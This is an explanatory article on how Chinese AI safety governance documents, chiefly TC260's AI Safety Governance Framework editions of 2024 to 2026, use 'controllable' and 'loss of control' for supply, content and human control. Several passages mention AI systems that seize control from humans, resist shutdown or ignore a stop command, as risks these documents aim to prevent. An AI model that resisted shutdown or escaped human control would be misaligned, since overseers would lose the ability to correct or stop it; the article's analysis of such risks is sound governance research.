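# Controllability and loss of control in Chinese AI safety governance frameworks

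## Who writes China's AI safety documents and what force they have

Chinese policy on artificial intelligence repeatedly uses the terms *kekong* (可控, "controllable") and *shikong* (失控, "loss of control"). Officials routinely ask that AI be safe, reliable and controllable. In recent documents, "loss of control" includes the possibility that an AI system escapes human command altogether. Neither term is specific to AI. Officials also describe a technology supply as "controllable" when no foreign government can cut it off, and risks and content as "controllable" when the authorities can keep them within bounds.

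The fullest official treatment of controllability and loss of control is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260, a Chinese standards committee, has issued in three editions, one each September from 2024 to 2026. The current edition, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), lists five principles and, under the fifth, calls for measures to ensure that AI always remains under human control. This call is not legally binding, and no regulator can fine a company for ignoring it, but Chinese agencies often turn such statements into technical standards, some of which are binding.

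### The issuing bodies

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet and data, and is also the office of a Communist Party commission on cyberspace. The law firm CMS, in *AI laws and regulation in China*, describes the CAC as the lead authority on AI, with other ministries responsible for parts of the field. For example, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles industrial development, and the Ministry of Science and Technology oversees the national ethics guidelines.

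National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) writes standards, which are technical specifications for how companies build and test products. It formally belongs to the national standards system, but the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) guides its work on AI, and the CAC's concerns shape the frameworks. Sources describe its position differently. *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024), from the state news agency Xinhua, describes it as a committee formed by the Standardization Administration, the agency in charge of national standards. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, places it under the CAC.

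The third body in this group is CNCERT/CC, the national computer emergency response centre, which deals with cyberattacks and other network incidents. Sheehan and Singer place it under the CAC as well.

Two institutions outside the cybersecurity system wrote the earlier statements of principle. In 2019 the Ministry of Science and Technology set up an expert committee, mostly academics, on the governance of "new generation" AI. The committee published its Governance Principles on 17 June 2019 and a Code of Ethics on 25 September 2021. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) is a non-profit research institute founded in 2018 with support from the same ministry and the Beijing city government. In May 2019 it issued the Beijing AI Principles with Peking University, Tsinghua University and other research bodies. BAAI trains AI models and is not a regulator.

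### From law to principle

Chinese documents on AI range from statutes to declarations of intent. In descending order of force:

1. A law comes from the national legislature or its standing committee. The *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) is the one that fixes the force of everything called a standard. No general AI law exists; as the business publication China Briefing notes, China took a comprehensive one off its legislative agenda for 2025 and chose to proceed by pilots, standards and targeted rules.
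2. A binding regulation comes from ministries and agencies. The CAC and six other departments issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services in July 2023, and providers must obey them.
3. A mandatory national standard carries the letters GB, for *guobiao*, "national standard". GB 45438-2025, in force since September 2025, obliges providers to label AI-generated content.
4. A recommended national standard carries the letters GB/T. The example that matters most for chatbots is GB/T 45654-2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which sets basic safety requirements for generative AI services.
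5. A TC260 practice guide gives practical advice. On 19 May 2026 the committee published one on ethics and safety in AI applications, numbered TC260-005; an EU-backed office that follows Chinese standards has put out an English version of the official commentary as SESEC's *Translation of Official Interpretation of TC260-005 Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster stresses that the committee's secretariat drafts guides of this series to explain and help with implementation, without binding anyone.
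6. A non-binding framework sets out risks and suggests countermeasures. The three editions of the AI Safety Governance Framework belong here.
7. A statement of principles names values and goes little further. The Beijing AI Principles are an example.

On paper, companies must apply mandatory standards (GB), while the state only "encourages" them to adopt recommended ones (GB/T), under Article 2 of the Standardization Law.

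According to China Briefing, regulators frequently use recommended standards to judge whether a company has complied with binding statutes such as the Cybersecurity Law or the Personal Information Protection Law. The recommended standard GB/T 45654-2025 is aimed mainly at generative AI services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, and is meant to support the filing and registration of those services, as well as testing. A company that has to register its chatbot with the authorities therefore has good reason to meet the standard, even though the law only recommends it. The standard's translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) think it is unclear how strictly anyone enforces the harder parts, given the fierce competition among Chinese developers and the speed at which they release models.

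Technical documents can also become national standards. TC260 published a technical document on generative AI safety in February 2024. By May the committee had drafted a national standard based on it. The issuers adopted the final text in April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November 2025. The drafting list includes CNCERT/CC, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek. Companies that will have to meet the standard thus helped write it, which may explain why an official recommendation influences them before anyone enforces it.

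### Three editions, 2024 to 2026

TC260 released Framework 1.0 on 9 September 2024 in Guangzhou, at the main forum of China Cybersecurity Week, an annual public-awareness event. *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, an article in the newsletter Geopolitechs, reports that TC260 led the drafting and collected input from across the AI community, while the CAC coordinated the release.

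Framework 2.0 followed at the same event on 15 September 2025. This time CNCERT/CC organised the drafting under the CAC's guidance, and AI institutions, research institutes and companies took part. The framework remained a TC260 technical document. Sheehan and Singer found that the acknowledgements list Alibaba and Huawei alongside the most influential technical organisations close to the government.

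Framework 3.0 was released on 14 September 2026 in Jinan, at the opening of that year's Cybersecurity Week. The official notice, carried as Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), again mentions the CAC's guidance but now names the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own centre for data and technology support as lead drafters, and does not mention CNCERT/CC. The academy is also a CAC institution, so the work stayed within the regulator's own institutions. The notice gives no reason for the change.

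Each edition expands on the one before. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025), from the European office SESEC, highlights three changes in the second edition. The drafters added a third class of risks, called "derivative" risks, which covers the wider social and environmental effects of AI use. They also introduced five grades of risk, from low to extremely serious, and organized the safety guidelines by stage of a system's life instead of by who was responsible. For the third edition, TC260 added material on AI agents and "embodied" AI, such as robots, and an appendix on managing the risks of agents.

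On 26 January 2025, four and a half months after the release of the framework's first edition, TC260 opened a public consultation on a draft AI standards system, a plan of the standards needed to carry the framework out. An annex matches standards to each class of risk in the framework, according to SESEC's *TC260 Calls for Comments on the Draft AI Security Standards System* (2025). By then, TC260 had published twelve recommended standards, one technical document and three implementation guidelines on AI security, and it was working on one mandatory standard, six recommended ones and another guideline.

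The framework cannot have prompted all the documents in the plan, since sixteen were already finished. Still, Sheehan and Singer reported by October 2025 that standards on labelling AI-generated content had taken effect. Follow-up came faster after the second edition. Ten days after its release, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for classifying and grading AI risks.

### *Anquan* and three other terms

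The Chinese title of the framework contains the word *anquan* (安全), which covers both safety and security. In English, safety usually means protection against accidents and unforeseen faults, and security means protection against people who intend harm, so translators have to choose. The Chinese issuers of GB/T 45654-2025 used "security requirements" in their own English title. CSET's translators chose "safety" for most passages because they judged that the writers mainly had accidents and unforeseen problems in mind.

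The frameworks are also described in English with both "safety" and "security". TC260 uses "safety" in its English title, while Xinhua reported the release of the first edition as a "security governance framework". The English text of that edition, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), sometimes pairs the two words ("safety and security risks") and sometimes switches between them within a few lines.

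*Anquan* is also the word in "national security" and "ideological security", and TC260 uses both phrases in its first edition to describe the dangers of AI-generated content. A Chinese official who calls for *anquan* in AI may be thinking of a malfunctioning car, a stolen model, a forbidden political text or a system that resists shutdown, and readers have to work out which from the surrounding passage.

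Three other terms come from the technical literature. Trustworthy AI is AI with a listed set of desired properties, such as reliability, transparency and fairness. Alignment, or value alignment (价值对齐), means making an AI system's behaviour fit chosen human values, and Chinese documents differ on whose values those are. An AI agent plans and carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a payment service, whereas a chatbot only answers questions.

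### Domestic roadmap or diplomacy

Observers disagree about whether TC260's frameworks are mainly diplomacy aimed at other governments or mainly a roadmap for Chinese regulators and companies. A passage about keeping AI under human control is a forecast of Chinese rules if the frameworks are a roadmap, but it commits China to little if they are diplomacy.

The case for reading the framework as diplomacy starts with its stated purpose. At the start of the first edition, TC260 said it had written the text to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative and to promote consensus among governments, international organisations, companies and others. The initiative, which China put forward in October 2023, is a diplomatic text that appeals to all states to build a widely shared framework for AI governance (Cyberspace Administration of China, *全球人工智能治理倡议*, 2023). TC260 also supplies an official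 English version of every edition, which a purely domestic document would hardly need. Sheehan and Singer point to passages in the second edition that call for cross-border cooperation, such as sharing information about new threats.

They nonetheless conclude that the framework is mainly domestic, chiefly because the first edition led to Chinese standards. They add that the CAC launched the second edition at Cybersecurity Week, a domestic event, although the United Nations General Assembly met the following week. There, China instead presented a loosely worded initiative on international cooperation in applying AI. In their view, the framework lets China lead by example abroad without laying the groundwork for any particular agreement.

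The record is a stronger argument than the launch at Cybersecurity Week, the CAC's own showcase, where the agency would probably present whatever it had ready in September, for any audience. Geopolitechs offers further support based on the division of labour within the Chinese state. It expected the CAC to keep to domestic regulation and leave global matters to a new international AI organisation that China was creating.

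Later events partly support each side. In the preface to the third edition, TC260 justifies the update by changes in the technology, especially the spread of agents, and does not mention the Global AI Governance Initiative. But it names the new World AI Cooperation Organization as a platform for international work and calls for a global governance framework with broad support at an early date. On 15 September 2026, a day after the framework's release, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun was asked about warnings from American AI researchers. He cited Framework 3.0 among China's efforts and called for safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control", according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks To Humanity* (2026).

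The framework could still be meant for domestic use even if the government quotes it abroad. Chinese commentary on the new edition also suggests this. Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that the framework is not mandatory but serves as a benchmark that regulators may follow. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) published his remarks in English. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents, according to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*.

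The framework does not show which risks the government will act on first. Sheehan and Singer counted nearly thirty risks in the second edition and asked how the party ranks them. They observe that the wish to control politically sensitive content has driven most of China's binding AI rules so far, with concerns about privacy, discrimination and jobs playing a smaller part. A risk listed in the framework has a fair chance of eventually getting a standard, but loss of human control competes for attention with matters that the CAC has policed for much longer.

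## Three meanings of "controllable" in Chinese policy

Chinese policy uses "controllable" (*kekong*, 可控) in three senses, which partly explains why it is hard to tell how officials rank loss of human control against their older concerns. The word combines *ke* (可), "can", and *kong* (控), "control", and does not specify who controls what. Supply control means that the state controls the chips, software and other technology the country depends on. Content control, which is part of broader risk management, means that regulators and companies keep an AI service's output within set limits. Human control means that a person can intervene in a running AI system, for example by shutting it down.

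### The state's command of its technology supply

Foreign companies encountered the term in September 2014, when the China Banking Regulatory Commission told banks to adopt "secure and controllable" (安全可控, *anquan kekong*) information technology. Mondaq's *International IT Companies Face Continuing Headwinds in China* lists the state planning commission and the ministries responsible for science and industry as its partners. The law firm King & Wood Mallesons dates the detailed implementing guidelines to 26 December 2014. Banks had to buy such technology for up to 75 percent of their networks and systems by 2019. In *Joint EU Industry Letter China Banking Regulation*, Germany's digital industry association, Bitkom, expected this to shut foreign companies out of the market almost entirely.

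The regulator did not at first publish the December guidelines, so companies had to work out from public reports what made a product "controllable". *PRC banking regulators impose tougher IT security rules on Chinese banks* (Regulation Tomorrow, 2015) listed the filing of source code, the human-readable text of a program, as one requirement. *Global push aims to change China's mind on bank rules* (Hughes, 2015), a Reuters article, reported that vendors would also have to adopt Chinese encryption algorithms. *What to Do About China's New Cybersecurity Regulations?*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, added intrusive audits and said that suppliers might have to build "back doors", which are hidden ways into a system. The evidence for the source code requirement is stronger than the evidence for back doors, since several accounts agree on it.

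The state wanted control over technology partly because it feared espionage. IEEE Spectrum's *China's New Rules Ask Tech Firms to Hand Over Source Code* traces the policy to Edward Snowden's exposure of American surveillance programmes, which prompted China to create a central leading group on cyberspace and try to rely less on foreign technology companies. The lawyers writing on Mondaq also saw industrial policy at work, with the authorities helping Chinese suppliers move into more valuable products.

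The foreign trade associations, by contrast, saw the bank as the controller. In their joint letter of April 2015, published by the United States Council for International Business (USCIB, 2015), they argued that financial institutions already have every incentive to build secure systems and must be free to choose the technology that suits them. On this view, a bank controls its computers when it can pick, test and replace them. The Chinese rules narrowed that choice, so a bank could lose some control over its own systems while the state gained control over the supply of technology.

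BusinessEurope (2015), a federation of European employers' groups, also complained that foreign suppliers had not been shown the full requirements, and thought the secrecy itself might breach World Trade Organization rules. It warned that the policy would also hurt Chinese banks by holding back their integration into the global market. Hughes reported that by March 2015 the United States had recruited Japan and the European Union to press China jointly. That year, the US Trade Representative's annual review of telecommunications trade criticised both the bank rules and a draft counterterrorism law, according to Akin Gump's *USTR Report Highlights Trade Concerns with China’s Banking Opinions and Draft*.

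In April, 31 trade associations from the United States, Europe and Japan asked the party's cyberspace leading group to halt the bank rules, according to Macau Daily Times' *Trade groups urge China to suspend rules on foreign technology* (2015). They feared the idea would spread, and in their letter they cited similar plans in telecommunications and a "Cybersecurity Review Regime", under which the authorities would test and audit internet products for "security and controllability".

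China made some concessions. Foreign ministry spokesman Hong Lei said that month that the authorities were amending the rules after taking advice from various parties, according to a news report reposted on the blog Kaiwind (2015). He defended the rules' purpose, noting that many countries have information security laws. The associations were nevertheless right that the approach would spread. By November, foreign groups were objecting to draft rules that extended it to insurers. An official at Japan's electronics industry association told Reuters that the draft was unclear and biased towards Chinese products, according to a report carried by Insurance Journal (2015).

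Nearly all of these details come from companies that stood to lose business, or from their lawyers and lobbyists, who all had reason to stress the harshest reading. Still, Hong Lei did not dispute in his defence that the state should decide which technology banks could safely buy.

Ten years later the same concern appears in AI policy, but the main fear has shifted from foreign products letting outsiders in, as in 2014, to foreign governments cutting those products off. In Framework 1.0, published in 2024, TC260 warns that certain countries may use export restrictions and technology barriers to disrupt the global AI supply chain, leaving China short of chips, software and tools. Chinese officials call the goal of not depending on foreign suppliers *zizhu kekong* (自主可控), roughly "independent and controllable". The framework's English text discusses the problem under "supply chain security"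 and uses "uncontrollable" only for AI that tries to seize control from humans, so a search for that word would miss the supply problem.

### Risks and content within set limits

In ordinary Chinese, to control something can mean to keep it within a certain range. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), takes this sense from a standard dictionary. It fits the work of regulators, who rarely handle AI systems directly but can set limits on them. A risk is controllable in this sense when someone has set a limit and someone has the means to enforce it.

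TC260 describes all of Framework 1.0 as a set of "control measures" based on risk management. Some of these measures limit what a product can do. Companies should remove functions that people might abuse, and an AI system should not offer services beyond its preset scope. These limits do not require a person to monitor the system while it runs.

The clearest use of *kekong* for content comes from a Framework 2.0 passage on "guardrails" that Tsinghua CISS quotes in its glossary. These safety measures around a large model combine lists of rules with classifiers, which are smaller models trained to recognise unwanted material. They check what users type in, block attempts to trick the model and stop it from giving out private data or other unwanted output. TC260 says their purpose is to ensure the "controllability, compliance and safety" of the generated content, so "controllable" here refers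 to the model's output. The state sets many of the limits through binding rules on generative AI and supporting standards, and the company that runs the service has to keep its product within them.

The limits cover more than politics. Framework 2.0 also warns of "loss of control" over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. A model learns the underlying science from its broad training data, and a retrieval tool, which looks up further documents while the model answers, can add to it. Extremists could then use the model to help them design or make a weapon. In this case people lose control of the knowledge, which existing weapons controls were meant to contain, but not of the AI system, which may be doing exactly what its user asks.

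The English word "control" has the same ambiguity. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification from the two main international standards bodies, notes that an earlier document on functional safety uses the word both for managing risk, by repeatedly assessing and reducing it, and for directing equipment. The specification adopts only the equipment sense. Chinese policy documents use *kekong* for both, often without indicating when the meaning changes.

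### A person's power to intervene

The equipment sense has an international definition in ISO/IEC 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), the field's basic vocabulary standard. The standard treats controllability as one aspect of trustworthy AI, along with reliability, explainability and others. It defines controllability as the property of an AI system that allows a controller to intervene in how the system functions, and the 2024 specification adopts this definition. A controller is an authorised human or another external agent, so a separate supervising program could also qualify.

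The specification sets two conditions. First, the system must be able to show its state to the controller, through internal readings or observable behaviour. Second, it must accept the controller's instructions and carry them out, so that its state changes. A chatbot with a stop button fails the first condition if the operator cannot see that anything is wrong, and the second if pressing the button has no effect.

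ISO/IEC also defines an "out of control state", in which a system is unsafe and cannot listen for, or carry out, workable instructions. The listed causes include a broken communication link, a system fault, a shortage of resources and a security problem. The definition does not require the system to have goals of its own.

An automated system can still be controllable. ISO/IEC 22989 defines an automated system as one that works without human intervention under specified conditions, and an autonomous system as one that can change its own goal or intended area of use without outside intervention or oversight. A chatbot that answers customers overnight with nobody watching is automated, but it remains controllable if an engineer can step in. It would be autonomous if it could rewrite its own purpose and nobody could prevent it.

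China has its own vocabulary standard for AI, GB/T 41867-2022. The market regulator and the national standards agency issued it on 12 October 2022, and it took effect on 1 May 2023, according to Tsinghua CISS's glossary. It appeared three months after ISO/IEC 22989 and covers the same subject, so some overlap is likely, but it is unconfirmed whether the two standards define controllability the same way. ISO/IEC deliberately leaves open who or what does the controlling, so a Chinese definition that accepted only human controllers would be narrower.

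Chinese diplomats have already proposed a stricter standard for weapons than the international ISO/IEC definition, which would let another machine intervene instead of a human. In a 2022 working paper, they said states should ban unacceptable autonomous weapons and regulate acceptable ones. According to the English version quoted by Tsinghua CISS, acceptable weapons may have some autonomy but must stay under human control and allow human intervention at any time.

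Intervention also comes in degrees. Li Qiang, a scholar of military law who wrote the 2025 glossary entry, suggests applying to AI systems, by analogy, two tests that international lawyers use to decide whether a state controls an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it supports the group and also helps to organise, coordinate or plan its military actions. It has "effective control" over a particular act if it gave direct orders for that act. An operator who configures a chatbot and supervises its work would then have something like overall control. An operator who orders each action would have effective control, which is tighter but makes the work slower.

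### "Safe, reliable and controllable"

Chinese documents often use the phrase *anquan, kekao, kekong* (安全、可靠、可控), or "safe, reliable and controllable". The phrase can carry all three meanings of *kekong* because it leaves open who controls the technology and what the control is meant to prevent. *Anquan* is also ambiguous, since it can mean "safe" or "secure". In a sentence about bank computers, "secure and controllable" suggests protection from foreign suppliers. In a sentence about a robot, the same two Chinese words suggest that the machine will not hurt anyone and that somebody can stop it.

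The surrounding text usually makes the meaning clear. Framework 2.0 calls for the evolution of AI technology to be safe, reliable and controllable. Read alone, this could be about a country steering its industry, because "controllable" describes the development of a whole technology. But the sentence continues, in the passage Tsinghua CISS quotes, with a call to prevent loss-of-control risks that threaten human survival and to keep AI always under human control, which makes human control the most natural reading. The 2022 working paper on weapons uses the same three adjectives for acceptable weapon systems and requires them to comply with international humanitarian law. There, the demand for human intervention at any time makes the meaning clear.

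When a document doesn't say who should have control, each reader can assume a different controller. An industry ministry may think of domestic chips, the CAC of lawful output, and an engineer of an emergency stop. This ambiguity may be part of the phrase's appeal, since agencies with different duties can all endorse it. But it also means that a company promising "controllable" AI has not committed to anything specific.

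### One chatbot and three kinds of control

Suppose a Chinese bank puts a foreign-made chatbot on its website and runs it on imported chips in its own data centre. A customer asks about a banned subject and gets a banned answer. An engineer notices and sends a stop command, and the chatbot stops.

Human control held because the engineer could see what the chatbot was doing and it followed the engineer's commands, which meets both of ISO/IEC's conditions. Content control failed because the answer reached the customer before anyone stepped in. Supply control is also missing because the bank depends on foreign companies for the model and the chips, and a foreign government could block replacements or updates. The same chatbot is therefore controllable to the engineer but not to the content regulator or to an official worried about export restrictions.

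Changing a few details makes only one kind of control fail at a time:

| The chatbot | Supply control | Content control | Human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original case: foreign model, imported chips, banned answers, stops on command | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| Foreign model, imported chips, permitted answers, stops on command | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| Chinese model, Chinese chips, banned answers, stops on command | Holds | Fails | Holds |
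| Chinese model, Chinese chips, permitted answers, ignores the stop command | Holds | Holds | Fails |

When only supply control fails, the service still works well and breaks no content rule, so customers notice nothing until a foreign supplier withdraws. The 2014 bank rules apparently required giving the authorities the source code, which would let them look for hidden defects but would not provide replacement chips.

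If only content control fails, the bank can still be in trouble with the CAC, even if its chatbot is entirely Chinese and staff can reliably stop it. The bank needs better filters. Stopping the chatbot would end both the banned answers and the service, so human control is a crude substitute for content control.

When only human control fails, the chatbot is Chinese in every part and has never given a banned answer, but the engineer's stop command does nothing, perhaps because of a broken link to the server. This failure is the easiest to miss because the bank's purchase records show where the chips came from and its logs show what the chatbot said, but people discover a broken stop command only when they try to use it. The 2024 specification therefore includes tests of whether control works.

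It also matters who the controller is. Suppose the chatbot runs on the foreign developer's servers and only the developer's staff abroad can stop it. The system is still controllable under ISO/IEC's definition, because an authorised person can intervene. But the bank has to ask another company to halt its own service, and Chinese regulators have no direct authority over that company's staff. The people who can stop the system work for the foreign supplier that supply control is meant to guard against.

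## Controllability in Chinese lists of trustworthy AI properties, 2019 to 2026

In the last example, the foreign supplier's staff could stop the chatbot, but the bank that depended on it could not. Chinese ministries, research institutes and standards bodies have addressed this gap differently in their lists of trustworthy AI properties.

Most Chinese lists of trustworthy AI properties, which began to appear in 2019, include controllability. The early lists treated it as a technical quality that developers should improve, alongside reliability and explainability. From 2021 some drafters also described it as a right or a duty, such as a right to leave an AI service or a duty to keep the final decision with humans. An engineer can check the technical quality by sending a command and watching what the system does, but checking the right or duty requires finding out who may give the command and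 who must make sure that it works.

### The two lists of 2019

BAAI's fifteen Beijing AI Principles of May 2019 fall into three groups. The seven on research and development are to do good, serve humanity, be responsible, control risks, be ethical, be diverse and inclusive, and open and share. The three on use are to use AI wisely and properly, secure informed consent, and provide education and training. The five on governance are optimising employment, harmony and cooperation, adaptation and moderation, subdivision and implementation (writing more detailed rules for particular fields), and long-term planning.

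The Beijing AI Principles place controllability under "Control Risks", which calls for continuous work on the maturity, robustness, reliability and controllability of AI systems, to keep data, the systems themselves and their surroundings safe. "Control" in the heading means managing danger, while the text treats controllability as one of four engineering qualities and does not explain how to recognise it. The Principles discuss trustworthiness separately, under "Be Ethical", and link it to fairness, transparency, explainability, predictability and the ability to trace and audit a system. A developer could therefore call a system trustworthy under the Principles without asking whether anyone can stop it.

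The principle on informed consent comes closer to giving people a power, because under it users should have a reasonable way to withdraw their data and end the service when something unexpected happens.

In the clause on long-term planning, BAAI and its partners called for continuous research into the risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, and of superintelligence, which would far exceed them. They also called for strategic designs to ensure that AI always benefits society and nature. This second demand concerns outcomes and does not mention control, so a superintelligence that nobody could switch off would meet it as long as the system remained beneficial.

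An official list followed about three weeks later, the Chinese central government's *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which the science ministry's expert committee drafted. The committee had collected suggestions online and consulted experts and other parties, according to the announcement that accompanied the Chinese text. Its eight principles are:

1. harmony and friendliness
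2. fairness and justice
3. inclusivity and sharing
4. respect for privacy
5. security and controllability (*anquan kekong*)
6. shared responsibility
7. open collaboration
8. agile governance

Under the fifth principle, AI systems should continuously improve their transparency, explainability, reliability and controllability, and "gradually" become auditable, supervisable, traceable and trustworthy. The committee thus treated controllability as a quality developers can work on now and trustworthiness as one that takes longer. It also called for robustness, resistance to tampering and the ability to assess and manage AI security.

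As worded, this passage makes AI systems responsible for their own improvement. The committee named developers, users and other interested parties only in the sixth principle, where it called for a mechanism to hold them accountable. The passage lists which qualities to improve, but doesn't specify how controllable a system has to be or who should be able to control it.

The rights in the 2019 principles concern information. The committee wanted to protect people's right to know and right to choose when companies handle personal data, and to give them ways to withdraw consent. It also wanted people to know when AI is in use and what the risks are. None of this lets a person interrupt the system. In its last principle, the committee calls for research on the risks of "increasingly advanced AI", a milder version of BAAI's long-term clause that leaves out the word superintelligence.

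### Rights to refuse, leave and suspend

In July 2021 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, published a white paper on trustworthy AI with a research arm of the online retailer JD.com. It lists five characteristics: reliable and controllable, transparent and explainable, data protection, clear responsibility, and diverse and inclusive. Controllability moved up to first place, but it was paired with reliability. The techniques that CAICT described in support of the list are for stability, explainability, privacy and fairness. Stability means that a system keeps working properly when someone feeds it misleading inputs or corrupted data, which is much closer to reliability than to a person's power to intervene. The white paper therefore offered engineers little that was specific to controllability.

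CAICT (2026) named the 2021 white paper as part of the basis for *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, its report on AI safety governance in industry. CAICT also observed that AI safety is harder to test than traditional network or data security and that defences are still exploratory.

Two months after the white paper, in September 2021, the science ministry's expert committee published its Code of Ethics. The code opens with six basic requirements: improve human well-being, promote fairness and justice, protect privacy and security, ensure controllability and trustworthiness, strengthen responsibility, and raise ethical literacy. The committee explained the fourth, *kekong kexin* (可控可信, "controllable and trustworthy"), entirely in terms of what people can do. It wrote that humans should have full power to make their own decisions, and that they have the right to choose whether to accept an AI service and to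 withdraw from an interaction with AI or suspend an AI system's operation at any time. It added that AI should always remain under human control.

These three rights have very different effects. If a hospital uses an AI system to decide which patients see a doctor first, a patient who prefers a nurse's judgement can refuse to use it, and one who has begun answering its questions can stop. If any patient could also suspend the system, however, one person could halt the service for everyone in the waiting room. It makes sense for the hospital or a regulator to have that power, but the committee gave all three rights to "humans" without saying who should hold each one.

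Under more detailed provisions later in the code, suppliers should offer users a simple way to turn an AI mode on or leave it. They should also monitor their systems, prepare for emergencies and be ready to help the relevant parties intervene in accordance with the law. The code does not name those parties.

The committee also kept the older idea. Its rules for research and development call for more transparency, explainability, reliability and controllability, nearly the same qualities as in 2019. The code therefore contains both versions, and they are compatible, since people can exercise a right to suspend a system only if it responds to the command. A system that responds to commands does not guarantee such rights, though. The hospital's technicians may be able to stop the system at any moment while patients have no way to avoid it.

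### The diplomatic lists of 2023 and 2025

The Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 calls on other states, rather than developers, to put people first, respect other countries' sovereignty when supplying AI to them, develop AI for good, treat states equally, and test and grade risks. It also calls on them to protect privacy, avoid discrimination, put ethics first, make decisions through broad consultation, develop technology for governing AI, and give developing countries a greater voice.

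The initiative mentions controllability early on, when it calls on states to cooperate in making AI technologies more secure, reliable, controllable and equitable. Its appeal on testing and grading risks is firmer. Research and development bodies should make AI more explainable and predictable, improve the truth and accuracy of data, and ensure that AI always remains under human control. They should also build technology that people can audit, supervise, trace and trust, the same four qualities that the expert committee wanted to reach "gradually" in 2019. The initiative thus makes human control a duty of the organisations that build AI but, unlike the 2021 code, gives people no rights against a system.

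In July 2025 the Chinese government followed up with an action plan on global AI governance. The official English text, *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Chinese Consulate General in Düsseldorf, 2025), again calls for "safety, reliability, controllability, and fairness" and states that only global solidarity can secure them while realising the potential of AI. The plan's six goals and principles, as worded in the China Government Network's *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), are serving the people, respecting sovereignty, being development-oriented, being safe and controllable, being fair and inclusive, and open cooperation.

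"Safe and controllable" is fourth here, between development and fairness. In a plan for cooperation between states, the phrase could cover an AI model, the industry that produces it or the international risks that come from both. Sovereignty appears two places earlier, but this does not settle the meaning, because a government that wants command over AI within its borders and an engineer who wants a working stop command could both accept the phrase.

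### From four principles to five

*AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025), an article in the newspaper Science and Technology Daily, described Framework 1.0 as closely tied to the 2023 initiative. However, their basic lists of properties differ by one word. In the framework, TC260 wanted to foster AI that is "safe, reliable, equitable, and transparent", while the initiative has "controllable" instead of "transparent". Elsewhere in the framework, TC260 also leaves out controllability when it describes the aim of its technical measures as improving safety, fairness, reliability and robustness.

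The four principles of 1.0 do not mention it either:

- be inclusive and prudent to ensure safety
- identify risks with agile governance
- integrate technology and management for a coordinated response
- promote openness and cooperation for joint governance and shared benefits

These principles describe how government, companies and the public should manage AI, but they do not specify what properties a well-behaved system should have. TC260 did include the danger of AI seizing control from humans, but only as the last item in its catalogue of risks. The principles themselves contain no instruction to developers to keep AI under human control, though Chinese committees had been including that instruction in their documents since 2021.

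TC260 gave no reason for the omission. The committee may have regarded controllability as part of safety, or considered loss of control too remote to warrant a principle. Transparency also suits a standards body, which can write specifications for disclosure and labelling more easily than for human control over future AI systems.

Framework 2.0 added human control to its principles. The fifth principle, on trustworthy application and the prevention of loss of control, requires safe, reliable and controllable technology and permanent human control. Jiang (2025) reported in the China Daily article *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* that Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, considered this a "major leap" in the logic of governance. In Wang's view, the main aim had shifted from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control.

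SESEC, by contrast, focused on the new risk classes and grades and did not mention the fifth principle. Both readings have some merit. A grading scheme can quickly become a technical standard, whereas nobody can test a product against a sentence about keeping AI under human control. Wang also had reason to stress the novelty, since his commentary appeared on the CAC's website. But Framework 3.0 supports his view that the direction had changed, because TC260 kept the fifth principle and rewrote it to address a current problem.

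Principle 1.5 of Framework 3.0 has the English title "Ensuring trustworthy application and preventing loss of control". In it, TC260 calls for stronger prevention of prominent risks, such as AI agents whose behaviour gets out of control, and for international agreement on governance to promote trustworthy use of AI worldwide. It also calls for laws and regulations, technical monitoring, early warning of risks and emergency response, which together should secure the "bottom line" of safety, prevent abuse and malicious use, and ensure that AI always remains under human control.

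Principle 1.5 ends with the same demand as in 2.0, but the text leading up to it has changed. It no longer contains the phrase "safe, reliable and controllable" or refers to threats to human survival, and instead addresses agents that misbehave today. But Principle 1.1 now calls for timely measures against risks to human survival and development, whereas in 1.0 it covered only national security, the public interest and individual rights. The introduction to the principles also supports research into common rules for catastrophic AI risks.

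Principle 1.5 makes human control the result of a whole system of governance, to which lawmakers, monitoring bodies and emergency teams all contribute. TC260 does not single out an operator who must be able to intervene. As in 2024, it also calls for an ecosystem of research and application that is safe, reliable, fair and transparent.

The word *kekong* occurs only once in the chapter on principles, in 1.1, where TC260 applies it to regulatory arrangements that keep risk within bounds, not to AI systems. One such arrangement is the "sandbox", in which companies try out new products under supervision and regulators tolerate some mistakes. The preface contains a broader use, in a guiding principle of raising risk awareness and ensuring that things are "safe and controllable" (安全可控), which Xinhua repeated in the release notice.

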